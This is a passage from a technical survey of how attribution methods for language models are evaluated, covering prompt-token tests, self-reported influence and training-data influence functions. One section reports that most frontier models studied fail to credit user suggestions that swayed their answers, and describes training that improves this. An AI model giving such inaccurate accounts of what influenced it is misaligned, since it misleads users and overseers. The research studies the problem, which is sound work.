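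Scores with a large completeness error can still rank tokens usefully. On OLMoE, Nguyen removed up to 12 tokens in order of their scores and compared the effect with five random orders. The attribution order did better for 91% of the answer tokens, and for 78% when tokens were added back instead. The completeness error correlated only weakly with how far a ranking beat random order (rank correlations of −0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion). A developer could therefore use these scores to decide which words to examine first, but not to claim that a word accounts for 30% of the output. Random order is also a weak baseline, and the experiment didn't include erasure or the gradient norm, which might have found the same words with far fewer passes.

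## How can attributions for free-form answers be tested?

Researchers can test a classifier's attributions by removing the high-scoring words and checking whether the label changes, but a free-form answer has no label. Deleting almost any word from a prompt will change the phrasing somewhere in a 300-token answer, so counting changed answers wouldn't separate important words from unimportant ones. Even the fluent rewrites that Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used require a second label as a target.

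### Comparing predictions for the next token

One test treats each generated token as a label and measures how far its probability falls when the prompt is damaged. Zhao and Shan found that this probability is too sensitive, because the drop was often about as large as the original probability. If the model gives "seven" a probability of 0.30 and any damage to the prompt lowers it to 0.001, a good attribution and a bad one both score 0.299.

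They therefore compare the model's predictions over the whole vocabulary before and after the change, using the Hellinger distance:

$$H(P, Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{\sum_{v} \big(\sqrt{p_v} - \sqrt{q_v}\big)^2}$$

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. However, it also counts changes that don't affect the answer. Suppose "seven" has a probability of 0.9 and "eight" has the other 0.1. If a deletion moves that 0.1 from "eight" to "six", the distance is 0.32. If it lowers "seven" to 0.6 and raises "eight" to 0.4, the distance is only 0.26, although the answer is much less certain.

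Zhao and Shan combined this distance with soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which avoid having to choose how many tokens to remove. These tests scale the attribution scores to between 0 and 1 and use them as probabilities. To test sufficiency, each part of the prompt survives with a probability equal to its score $s_i$, and otherwise its embedding becomes zero. To test comprehensiveness, it survives with probability $1 - s_i$. With $H_0$ as the distance when every embedding is zero,

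$$\text{soft sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\ H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0} \qquad \text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0}$$

Higher is better for both.

Their own attribution method, ReAGent, needs only the model's output probabilities. It starts from random scores and repeats three steps:

1. Replace a random 30% of the tokens with words that RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, predicts for those positions.
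2. Measure how far the probability of the target token falls. The larger the fall, the more the replaced tokens' scores rise and the others' scores drop.
3. Stop once the target stays among the model's top three predictions when RoBERTa's words replace the lowest-scoring 70% of tokens.

Zhao and Shan compared ReAGent with seven other methods on six base models. One set of prompts calls for a single-word completion. For example, a traveller lands in "Japan", an irrelevant sentence follows, and the model should complete "the capital" with "Tokyo". The other two sets ask why a character in a short story did something, or ask for the continuation of a Wikipedia entry. For these two sets, they scored only every fifth token of the answer to save computation. The table shows the logarithm of each method's score divided by the score of random numbers, averaged over the six models, so zero means no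 better than random.

| Method | Single word, compr. | Story questions, compr. | Wikipedia, compr. | Single word, suff. | Story questions, suff. | Wikipedia, suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAGent | 5.40 | 4.50 | 1.98 | 1.14 | 1.02 | 1.09 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.87 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| LIME | 0.41 | 0.25 | 1.91 | −0.01 | −0.09 | 0.46 |
| Average attention | −0.28 | 2.16 | 1.18 | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.30 |

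If these are natural logarithms, 5.40 means a score about 220 times that of random numbers, which is a suspiciously large advantage for ranking about 36 tokens better.

The lead also depends on ReAGent's settings. On the smallest GPT-2 model, seven trials gave comprehensiveness scores between 1.48 and 4.01 on the single-word prompts, and the main comparison uses 4.01. At 1.48, ReAGent would rank below gradient times input (1.79) and Integrated Gradients (1.83).

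On the same model and prompts, Zhao and Shan checked whether the top-ranked tokens included the word that determines the answer, such as "Japan". They did 93.0% of the time for ReAGent and 93.6% for average attention, although attention did no better than random on the soft tests. The check is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, but a model that completes the sentence with "Tokyo" almost certainly used "Japan".

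### Scores that rise when more words survive

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that the soft tests favor methods that give higher scores overall. The tests use each word's score to set the probability that the word is kept, so higher scores keep more of the prompt in the sufficiency test and remove more of it in the comprehensiveness test. Both effects raise a method's result, whether or not it ranks the words well.

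In a ten-word prompt where only "Sunday" affects the next token, keeping "Sunday" leaves the prediction unchanged, while removing it changes the prediction as much as blanking the whole prompt. The average soft sufficiency is therefore the probability of keeping "Sunday", which is its score. The average soft comprehensiveness also equals this score.

| Attribution | Score for "Sunday" | Score for each other word | Words kept, on average | Soft sufficiency |
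|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks out "Sunday" | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Same score for every word | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Picks out "Sunday", rescaled to keep five words | 0.79 | 0.47 | 5 | 0.79 |

The second attribution contains no information, yet it beats the first because it keeps about six times as many words.

Huang and Chan found the same thing on IMDB film reviews with an instruction-tuned Llama model. Random scores kept 80 words on average and got 0.132 for soft sufficiency. Four gradient-based methods kept 18 to 21 words and got 0.086 to 0.089. Value Zeroing, a form of erasure inside the network, kept 8 words and got 0.032. Only Grad-ELLM, their own method, which combines gradients and attention, beat random scores, and it kept 62 words.

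Their correction is the rescaling in the last row of the table. They raise every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average score equals a set value $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

The words stay in the same order, and every method now keeps the same expected number of words. They repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and use the area under the resulting curve.

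ReAGent no longer leads after the correction. On the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, its average sufficiency was the lowest of the eight methods, ahead only of random scores. On the story questions and the Wikipedia continuations, its comprehensiveness was slightly below that of random scores for both models. Huang and Chan don't report how many words ReAGent kept before the correction, and they tested different models, so the flaw may not fully explain the earlier result. But that result is no longer good evidence for using ReAGent on a chat model.

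The other methods don't look much better. On SST-2, random scores had higher comprehensiveness than all eight methods for one model and all but Grad-ELLM for the other. Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but for one of them this was due to a single dataset of yes-or-no questions. Without that dataset, attention, Value Zeroing and DeepLIFT (another gradient method) all had higher averages than Grad-ELLM.

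Most methods beat random scores only when at least half of the prompt was kept. Huang and Chan aren't sure whether this is because the model can't do the task without surrounding words or because the methods rank the top words badly. Anyone who reads a heatmap by looking at its five brightest words is therefore relying on the words the test supports least. The correction also leaves the zeroed embeddings unlike any text the models were trained on.

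### What "worse than random" means

Basu and Chakraborty compare each method's top tokens with random sets of the same size, so their win rates avoid the problem of unequal amounts of text. In their main tests, models produce a single label, but any removal test on free-form answers also requires choosing a replacement operator, and their results show how much that choice matters.

An attribution method is called worse than random, or anti-faithful, when its win rate is below 50%. A rate far below that means the method consistently gives high scores to tokens the model doesn't need, such as an opening "a".

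Nearly a third of their English results under deletion were worse than random, but half of those 18 win rates were between 45% and 50%, and the margins of error published for other results of this kind are around five percentage points. Only two were below 40%. Ties also count as losses, which lowers the win rate expected by chance for very short texts. If the method keeps one token out of five, a random choice matches it a fifth of the time, so choosing at random would win only 40% of comparisons.

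The table shows how the win rates changed when words from other texts in the dataset filled the gaps:

| Model and data | Attribution | Deletion | Filler words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | Attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | Gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, e-SNLI | Attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, SST-2 | Attention | 68.4% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.2, IMDB | Attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |
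| DeepSeek 7B, IMDB | Attention | 84.6% | 80.5% |

For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention does slightly better than the gradient in the deletion test but about 41 points worse in the filler-word test. Both tests are reasonable, yet they would lead a developer to choose different methods.

Deleting words tends to make attribution methods look better than they are on short texts. If eight words of a ten-word review are deleted and only "gorgeous" and "seductive" are left, the model easily answers "positive" because no negative words remain. If the eight words are replaced with filler instead, "gorgeous" and "seductive" have to outweigh the filler, which may include words like "slow" and "familiar". In Basu and Chakraborty's illustration, using filler instead of deletion lowers the win rate from 92% to 44%.

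Filler words aren't neutral either. They add random variation to every comparison, which should pull win rates towards 50% even for a good method. On e-SNLI, where the label depends on how two sentences relate, words from other examples can also create a new contradiction. So the 42.6% may understate how well attention did, and the 86.4% may overstate it.

On the long IMDB reviews, replacing words with filler instead of deleting them raised attention's win rate for four of the seven models. Basu and Chakraborty suggest this is because deleting most of a long review badly degrades the text, whereas filler preserves its length. The 44-point gap is an extreme case. Across the 21 attention results on shorter texts, deletion gave the higher win rate two thirds of the time, and the median gap was 1.7 points.

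Attention's win rate also depended on the prompt's wording, ranging from 43% to 73% for GPT-2 on SST-2. In a smaller trial, it was 60% when tokens were deleted but 13% when they were replaced with "unknown word" tokens. Checking attributions against human judgement wouldn't settle which figure to trust, because for three models on e-SNLI, the overlap between the top tokens and the words people had marked was uncorrelated with the win rate.

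### Comparing the meaning of whole answers

The tests so far look at one prediction at a time. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, let the model write new answers and check whether a particular statement survives. They give a model a list of facts about a person, one per sentence, and ask for a biography that uses only those facts. An attribution method then selects the facts behind one sentence of the biography. The test has three steps:

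1. Give the model only the selected facts, and measure how well its new answer preserves the original sentence (sufficiency).
2. Give it everything except the selected facts, and measure the same thing (comprehensiveness, which in this version should be low).
3. Subtract the second number from the first. A larger gap is better.

They measure preservation in three ways. The first uses an entailment model, a classifier that judges whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The second takes the cosine similarity between the original sentence and the closest sentence in the new answer. The third calculates how probable the original sentence still is, without using the new answer. Its scale runs from 0 (as probable as with no prompt) to 1 (as probable as with the full prompt).

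These gaps are for biographies written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. ESCI is Rezaee and colleagues' own method, a small network that learns which sentences belong together from recorded prompts and answers. String matching picks the facts whose wording is most similar to the sentence.

| Facts selected by | Entailment | Cosine similarity | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, adapted to whole sentences | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
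| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| Llama's own explanation | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| String matching | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Random choice | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

String matching, which doesn't use the model at all, ranks next to last of these methods on entailment but first by a wide margin on log-probability. The log-probability result is plausible, since the model was told to restate the facts and may well have copied the matching ones. But a method can therefore score high on this task without any information about how the model works. Rankings also varied by metric on a second model, Gemma-2-9B. Its explanations of its own biographies had the largest entailment gap of any method in the comparison (0.289) but a negative cosine similarity gap (−0.065).

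Rezaee and colleagues treat entailment as the gold standard because it ignores differences in wording. Their version has a problem of its own, however. It discards the "neither" verdict and splits the probability between the other two:

$$\text{preservation} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{entail}}}}{e^{z_{\text{entail}}} + e^{z_{\text{contradict}}}}$$

Suppose the original sentence gives a birthplace and the new biography doesn't mention one. The correct label is "neither". If the entailment model assigns logits of 5 to "neither", 0 to entailment and −1 to contradiction, the probability of entailment is less than 1%. Discarding "neither" raises that probability to 73%, so the new biography gets a high score for a fact it left out.

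This may partly explain why preservation stayed surprisingly high after the facts selected by ESCI were removed. It was still 0.51 for Llama and 0.57 for Gemma, not much below the 0.62 and 0.80 with only those facts present. Rezaee and colleagues attribute the limited drop to memory, since a model can write plausible text about a person from what it learned in training. Both explanations are possible, and reporting how often the entailment model's output was "neither" would help distinguish them.

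Memorized facts are a serious problem for any test of this kind. If the prompt includes the sentence "Beyoncé was born in Houston" and someone deletes it, the model may still write "Houston" from memory. The sentence then gets no credit. This is correct if the question is whether deletion changes the answer, but the model may have used the sentence when it was there. The invented password in the hidden-message test avoids this problem, and replacing real facts with invented ones would do the same for biographies.

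The gap also doesn't control for the number of facts selected. Rezaee and colleagues kept every sentence with a positive score when they tested the baseline methods, and a method that selects more sentences will tend to have higher sufficiency and lower comprehensiveness. A method that selected the entire prompt would probably get an excellent gap. Huang and Chan found the same flaw in the soft tests, and comparing methods at a fixed number of sentences would remove it.

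### Asking a second model to guess the answer

Another approach is to show the high-scoring words to a second model and see whether it can work out the answer. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) calls this answerability. For example, given the prompt "LeBron James professionally plays the sport of", they keep the half of the words that an attribution method ranks highest and ask a judge model, Llama-3.3-70B, to supply the missing word. The answerability rate is the share of prompts where the judge gives the correct word.

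The test was built to evaluate Noiser, an attribution method that adds random noise to one token's embedding at a time. Noiser first searches for the largest amount of noise that can be added to each token without changing the model's prediction. It then applies the smallest of these amounts to each token in turn and scores the token by how much the probability of the output drops. This is meant to disturb the model without moving its input far from normal text.

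The table shows averages over six models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, on prompts whose missing word completes a well-known fact. The soft score is the sum of soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency, again expressed as a logarithm relative to random scores.

| Method | Answerability rate | Soft score |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 51% | 0.46 |
| Noiser | 45% | 1.81 |
| LIME | 39% | 0.44 |
| Gradient times input | 31% | 0.59 |
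| Integrated Gradients | 20% | 0.48 |

Noiser has by far the highest soft score, but the score is uncorrected, so methods that keep more words score higher. On answerability, where every method keeps half of the words, plain erasure does better than Noiser.

Answerability measures plausibility, as Ghasemi Madani and colleagues say, rather than faithfulness. The judge can answer "basketball" from LeBron James's name alone, whatever the other model relied on. If a small model had based the answer "basketball" on the word "sport" and not on the name, an accurate attribution would leave out "LeBron" and the judge would probably fail. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues also give no rate for a random half of the words, so it's unclear how much of the 51% is due to erasure's choice of words.

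So far the test covers only single-word answers. For a long answer, a judge could read the selected sentences and say whether they support a given claim. That would be useful for checking citations, but it wouldn't show that the model used those sentences.

### Models that give out only text

Companies that sell access to closed models don't share gradients or attention weights, and often don't share probabilities. A user can still ask the model what influenced its answer. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested whether models answer this question correctly. They gave models trivia questions along with a user's suggested answer, which was sometimes wrong, and told them to end with a line naming the information they had relied on, or "none".

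To find out whether the suggestion really mattered, they removed it and collected four new answers:

- The suggestion is influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it present and at most one of the four new answers matches it.
- It is non-influential if the model gave a different answer in the first place, or if at least three of the four new answers match the suggestion anyway.
- If exactly two match, the case doesn't count.

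This procedure measures total effect by resampling, as Bogdan and colleagues did in their study of reasoning steps, but it uses four samples instead of 100, so its labels are noisy. If a model gives a certain answer a quarter of the time whether or not the user suggests it, the procedure would still label the suggestion influential about 18% of the time by chance. Human annotators reviewed 100 cases where the model's statement conflicted with the label and questioned only 8 of the labels, so this noise was probably not the main source of error.

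Zhou and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of influential suggestions a model credits and the share of non-influential ones it doesn't. A model that always answers "none" scores 0.50. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine credited only 1% to 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of the influential suggestions but also 65% of the others, while GPT-5.5 credited 55% and 23%.

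A simple rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer matches it does better than any of these models. Its balanced accuracy is 0.76 to 0.89 across the three main open models and the question sets, mainly because models rarely give a suggested wrong answer unless the suggestion influenced them. But the rule can't distinguish a model that followed the user's suggestion from one that would have given the same answer anyway, which is what a user would most want to know.

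Zhou and colleagues also trained open models to make better statements. Their method, CREDIT, takes a model's own responses, corrects only the final line to match the measured influence, and fine-tunes the model on the result. The table compares it with other approaches on Qwen3-8B:

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Influential suggestions not credited | Non-influential suggestions credited | Balanced accuracy |
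|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 100% | 1% | 0.49 |
| Told to credit only what changed the answer | 96% | 3% | 0.51 |
| Trained to admit influence in its reasoning | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| CREDIT with shuffled labels | 78% | 22% | 0.50 |
| CREDIT | 14% | 14% | 0.86 |

The third version often admitted the influence in its reasoning (balanced accuracy 0.74), but never in its final answer. The fourth version shows that learning the format isn't enough. Even when the answer agreed with the suggestion, which makes the simple matching rule useless, CREDIT raised balanced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.77.

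The improvement carried over only partly to kinds of information not used in training. CREDIT trained on user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs and another AI's answers. Statements about two other kinds also improved, but statements about notes in the system prompt hardly did. A version trained only on user suggestions got worse at crediting tool outputs (from 0.72 to 0.53). It had apparently learned to look for one kind of source rather than to judge whether its answer depended on the information. Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the trained models can introspect.

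Customers can't usually retrain a closed model this way, but they can run the removal test, since it needs only text. A prompt with ten documents requires 41 answers, one with every document present and four with each document removed in turn. Like erasure, the test can miss documents that repeat each other. Zhou and colleagues used questions with one short answer, which made it easy to check with a judge model whether two answers matched. For a 300-token answer about ferries, the user would first have to choose a claim to track, such as the time of the last ferry.

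## Why do long answers distort attribution to training examples?

If the ferry model gives the wrong hour, the cause may be its training data rather than the prompt. The most direct way to measure how much one training example mattered is to retrain the model without it and compare the outputs, which is called leave-one-out retraining. Testing each of 100,000 examples this way takes 100,000 training runs, so practical methods estimate the effect from gradients.

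The gradients used to attribute outputs to training examples measure how a loss or an output changes with the model's parameters, while those behind heatmaps measure how it changes with the input. In a classifier, each training example has one label and contributes one gradient, but in a chat model, a training answer may have one token or several hundred, each with its own gradient. How a method combines these gradients affects which examples rank highest.

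### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of giving one training example more or less weight. They come from statistics, and Koh and Liang brought them into deep learning in 2017.

Write $L(z, \theta)$ for the loss on example $z$ of a model with parameters $\theta$. The loss is the number that training tries to reduce, and for a language model it is the negative log-probability of the text it should produce. Training finds the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise the average loss $J$ over all $N$ examples. Now give example $z_m$ an extra weight $\epsilon$. At the new minimum, the total gradient is zero:

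$$\nabla J(\theta) + \epsilon\, \nabla L(z_m, \theta) = 0$$

Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$ shows how fast the minimum moves:

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_m, \theta^*)$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. For a target $f$, such as the log-probability of an answer, the influence of $z_m$ is then

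$$I_f(z_m) = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_m, \theta^*)$$

The rightmost term, $\nabla L$, is the direction in which the example's loss rises fastest. The minus sign reverses it, because training lowers the loss. $H^{-1}$ scales the resulting step by how freely the parameters can move. Where the training data tightly constrain a parameter, the curvature is high and the parameter barely shifts. $\nabla f$ converts the parameter shift into a change in the target.

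With a single parameter, all three factors are ordinary numbers. Suppose the example's gradient is −2, the curvature is 4 and the target's gradient is 3. The influence is $-3 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times (-2) = 1.5$. Adding a second copy of the example to a training set of 1,000 corresponds to $\epsilon = 1/1000$, so the target should rise by 0.0015. If the curvature were 40, the rise would be 0.00015.

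### From digits to deep networks

One of the two main ways researchers checked these scores on classifiers was to compare them with leave-one-out retraining. *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data* (Liu and Yang, 2024) cites Koh and Liang's experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, as evidence that the scores agree with the retraining results.

The second was to look for wrong labels. A mislabelled example tends to have a large influence on itself, because few similar examples support its label. Bae and colleagues (2022) changed 10% of the MNIST labels and ranked the examples by self-influence. About 60% of the wrong labels were in the top tenth of the ranking, compared with 10% for random order. This makes the scores useful for cleaning data, but it doesn't show that they correctly measure one example's effect on another. Han and colleagues (2020) used influence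 functions to find data artifacts, or accidental shortcuts, in text.

Agreement with retraining is much weaker in deep networks. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) gives two reasons. A large network has many equally good minima, so the new minimum isn't well defined, and developers usually stop training before the network reaches any minimum.

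What influence functions approximate instead is a change to the finished model. Take the trained network, give one example extra weight, and adjust the parameters while penalising changes to the network's outputs on the training data and to the parameters themselves. The formula for this version is

$$I_f(z_m) \approx -\nabla f^\top\, (G + \lambda I)^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_m)$$

Here $G$ is a version of the Hessian that treats the network's outputs as linear in its parameters, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ limits how far the parameters move in directions with little curvature. Pushing a finished model away from an example differs from training a model that never saw it.

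For a model with a billion parameters, $G$ has $10^{18}$ entries. Grosse and colleagues used the EK-FAC approximation, which treats the layers as independent, to reach models of up to 52 billion parameters. On an 810-million-parameter language model, EK-FAC scores matched the effects of adjusting the finished model better than plain gradient products did. They did not test how well that adjustment captures real training. Whether such scores predict a model's behaviour after retraining is a separate question.

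### The gradient dot product

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, leaves out curvature entirely. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, restate its derivation. One training step on example $z$ with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters by $-\eta \nabla L(z)$. To a first approximation, the loss on another example $z'$ then changes by

$$-\eta\, \nabla L(z') \cdot \nabla L(z)$$

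If the dot product is positive, training on $z$ also helps with $z'$. TracIn adds up these products over checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training:

$$\text{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_k \eta_k\, \nabla L(z', \theta_k) \cdot \nabla L(z, \theta_k)$$

This method needs only gradients, so it takes far less compute than inverting a curvature matrix. But it adds up the immediate effects of single steps without accounting for how each step changes the rest of training, so it doesn't estimate what would have happened if the developers had left the example out from the start.

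### Adding up or averaging

Both methods multiply by the training example's gradient, so an example with a larger gradient tends to get a larger score. For a long answer, that gradient combines many token gradients.

Suppose the gradients of an answer's $M$ tokens are independent and each has size 1. In a space with millions of dimensions, independent gradients are almost perpendicular, so their squared sizes add. Their sum therefore has size about $\sqrt{M}$, and their average has size about $1/\sqrt{M}$. For a 4-token answer, the sum is about 2 and the average is about 0.5, while for a 400-token answer, the sum is about 20 and the average is about 0.05.

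This can reverse a ranking. In the following example, the target's gradient has size 1, and the long answer's gradient is closer to it in direction.

| Training answer | Cosine with the target's gradient | Dot product, averaged tokens | Dot product, summed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 400 tokens | 0.3 | 0.015 | 6 |

Averaging over tokens puts the short answer first by a factor of more than three, while summing puts the long answer first by a factor of 30. Either method can be right, depending on whether training gives equal weight to every token (the sum) or to every answer (the average). But a user who sees only the ranked list can't tell how much of the order comes from length.

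Real tokens aren't independent, as Xia and colleagues point out, because the words of an answer are related in meaning. Suppose each token's gradient has size 1, with a component of 0.3 in a direction that the whole answer shares, and the rest is independent. Averaging shrinks the independent part but not the shared part. The averaged gradient then has size 0.56 for 4 tokens and 0.30 for 400, so the short answer's gradient is less than twice as large as the long one's, instead of 10 times. If the gradients are summed, the long answer's gradient is 54 times as large as the short one's, instead of 10 times.

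Xia and colleagues found that averaged gradients get smaller with length in all the instruction-tuning datasets they examined. Grosse and colleagues largely avoided the problem because all of their training sequences had 512 tokens. They summed over tokens, as their mathematics required, but with equal lengths, summing instead of averaging only multiplies every score by the same number. The choice between summing and averaging matters for instruction-tuning data because it mixes one-word answers with essays.

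For the answer being explained, adding up and averaging rank the training examples in the same order, just as they do with scores for prompt words, so the choice between them matters only when someone compares scores across answers.

Length can also bias the tests of these methods. *Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled evaluation of influence functions, checks which of two sequences a model prefers by comparing their summed log-probabilities. This favours the shorter sequence, since each extra token can only lower the sum. Dividing by length leaves a bias that depends on how the tokenizer splits words. In that study, "himself" is two tokens, while the other reflexive pronouns are one.

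### Comparing directions

Xia and colleagues built LESS to choose training data for a particular skill. Given a handful of examples of the skill, it picks the most useful 5% from a pool of about 270,000 instruction-tuning examples:

1. Fine-tune a model briefly on a random 5% of the pool, and save a checkpoint after each of four passes.
2. At each checkpoint, compute a gradient for every example in the pool and compress it to 8,192 numbers.
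3. Compare these with the gradients for the examples of the target skill.
4. Train the final model on the examples that match best.

For the third step, they replaced the dot product with the cosine:

$$\text{score}(z, z') = \sum_k \eta_k \cos\big(\nabla L(z', \theta_k),\ \Gamma(z, \theta_k)\big)$$

$\Gamma$ is the training example's gradient after rescaling by Adam, the usual optimiser for language models. The cosine divides out the size of both vectors, so it depends only on their directions.

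The table shows what this changed for Llama-2-7B. MMLU has multiple-choice questions, TydiQA has questions about passages in nine languages, and BBH has reasoning tasks with worked solutions. Each cell gives the test score after training, followed by the average length of the selected examples.

| Target | Random selection | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.5 (length 105) | 47.3 (length 11) | 50.2 (length 15) |
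| TydiQA | 52.7 (length 105) | 52.3 (length 20) | 56.2 (length 44) |
| BBH | 38.9 (length 105) | 37.4 (length 19) | 41.5 (length 101) |

With the dot product, LESS selected very short examples for all three targets and did no better than random selection on two of them. A model trained only on very short examples has little chance to learn to write long answers. Cosine similarity improved the score on all three targets.

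Cosine similarity between gradients ignores their size, so it discards information about how much an example would change the model. Suppose the model already predicts one training answer almost perfectly, so its gradient has size 0.001, while a second answer's gradient has size 1. If their cosines with a target gradient of size 1 are 0.5 and 0.4, the first answer ranks higher, even though a plain gradient step on the second would reduce the target's loss 800 times as much. Cosine similarity may be acceptable for choosing data, but it is a poor basis for saying which example caused an output.

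Cosine similarity still depends on answer length, and in this simple model it favours long answers. When tokens share a component of 0.3, the averaged gradient's cosine with the shared direction is 0.53 for 4 tokens and 0.99 for 400, because a longer answer averages away more of the unrelated part.

In practice, the remaining bias may instead favor short answers. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (2025) reports that target tasks with shorter answers got higher average influence. MMLU had the shortest answers and the highest influence, yet selecting data by influence made its results worse. The correlation between influence and length was −0.769 across six of the seven tasks, leaving out IFEval, a test of instruction following that didn't fit the pattern. With six points, a correlation that strong would arise by chance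 about 7% of the time, before accounting for the decision to leave out IFEval. Across individual examples, the correlation was only −0.083.

### When one token dominates

An alternative is to stop treating an answer as a single unit. The gradient of a training text is the sum of its token gradients $r_t$, so Grosse and colleagues split the influence in the same way:

$$I_f(z) \approx \sum_{t} q^\top (G + \lambda I)^{-1}\, r_t$$

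where $q$ is the gradient of the target with its sign reversed. This gives a heatmap over the training text. When they traced the completion "George Washington" to a passage containing "President George Washington", the heatmap often highlighted "President", because that is the position where the model learns to predict "George".

Grosse and colleagues warn against reading too much into the scores of single tokens. A token's gradient also reflects the words before it and the predictions after it. If the network gathers information at punctuation marks, a full stop may get the credit for a whole sentence. The researchers could learn little from whether a particular token's score was positive or negative.

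They also noticed that training texts whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens often seemed irrelevant to the output. To detect such texts, they divided the square root of the sum of the squared token scores by the sum of the scores' absolute values. This ratio is 1 if a single token has all the influence and 0.04 if 512 tokens share it equally. They marked texts with a ratio above two thirds as spurious but left open whether these were errors or real influence.

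Liu and Yang argued in 2024 that many such results are errors. On a simple digit classifier, they removed 100 training examples one at a time and found that the error in the attribution estimates grew in proportion to the size of the removed example's gradient. In language models, existing methods kept returning texts that contained tokens with large gradients, and retraining without those texts sometimes changed almost nothing.

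Cosine similarity divides by the size of the whole gradient, but this can't fix the distortion because it leaves the gradient's direction unchanged. Suppose 399 tokens of an answer have independent gradients of size 0.1 and one token has a gradient of size 20. That one token accounts for 99% of the squared size of the total, so it also determines the direction.

Liu and Yang's method, HAIF, therefore scales each token's gradient to size 1 before adding them up, and then scales the total:

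$$\text{score} = \nabla L(z') \cdot A\Big(\sum_j A(r_j)\Big), \qquad A(v) = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The test used invented people, each with a short biography that gave details such as a date of birth and a phone number. The models learned to answer questions about these people. When a model gave a correct detail, the attribution method had to find the right biography. The table shows how often the method ranked that biography first.

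| Method | What it scales to size 1 | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen1.5, 1.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | Nothing | 5.6% | 1.5% |
| Gradient cosine | The whole example | 12.2% | 2.8% |
| Influence function (EK-FAC) | Nothing | 9.3% | 25.9% |
| HAIF, first step only | Each token | 94.1% | 68.1% |
| HAIF | Each token, then the total | 95.6% | 78.8% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from scaling the tokens. The answer key is unusually reliable, because leave-one-out retraining identified the same biography as the key for every correct answer. But the test is easy in one respect, because the answers repeat text from the biographies, and Liu and Yang acknowledge that a text search would also do well.

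They therefore made a harder version, in which a biography names a festival and the model has to work out the date. HAIF's accuracy fell to 50.0% on the same GPT-2 model and 13.3% on the same Qwen model. These figures are hard to interpret, because retraining identified the expected biography for only 13% of the correct answers. In the other cases, a method that finds the expected biography matches the dataset's design but not the retraining result.

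HAIF scales every token to the same weight, which also has a drawback. A large gradient can mean that the model had something to learn at that position, such as an unfamiliar name, while a small one may come from a word it already predicted, such as "the".

### Form or content?

In the LESS table, the selected examples had an average length of 15 for a target with one-letter answers and 101 for a target with worked solutions. The gradients may have favored examples that involve the skills each target needs, or examples whose answers look like the target's.

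Xia and colleagues favour the first explanation, but their example fits either one. For a Bengali question about a passage, older methods chose Bengali texts from unrelated tasks, such as classifying hate speech. LESS chose an English question about a passage, so it wasn't matching the language. But each answer is a single year, because the Bengali question asks when Bengal was divided and the English one asks in which year researchers showed that quantum computers were possible.

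Ordinary benchmarks can't separate the two because tests of factual knowledge tend to be multiple-choice. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, separated them by rewriting the same questions in different answer formats. They took five benchmarks, covering trivia, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and the output of computer code, and wrote each in seven formats:

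| Class of format | Formats | Example answer |
|---|---|---|
| Binary judgement | True/False, Yes/No | True |
| Choice of four | A–D, 1–4, W–Z, a–d | B |
| Structured text | JSON, a notation for data | {"answer": "Paris"} |

This gave 35 datasets. Any two could share a task without a format, or a format without a task. The measurement had four steps:

1. Take 64 examples from each dataset, and compute the gradient of the average loss over the answer tokens.
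2. Leave out the parameters that convert tokens to vectors and back, so that shared vocabulary can't make two gradients similar.
3. For each pair of datasets, average the cosine over all 4,096 pairs of examples.
4. Correct for noise, because examples within one dataset also differ from one another.

If $\hat{c}(A,B)$ is the average cosine between datasets $A$ and $B$, and $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the averages within each, the corrected value is

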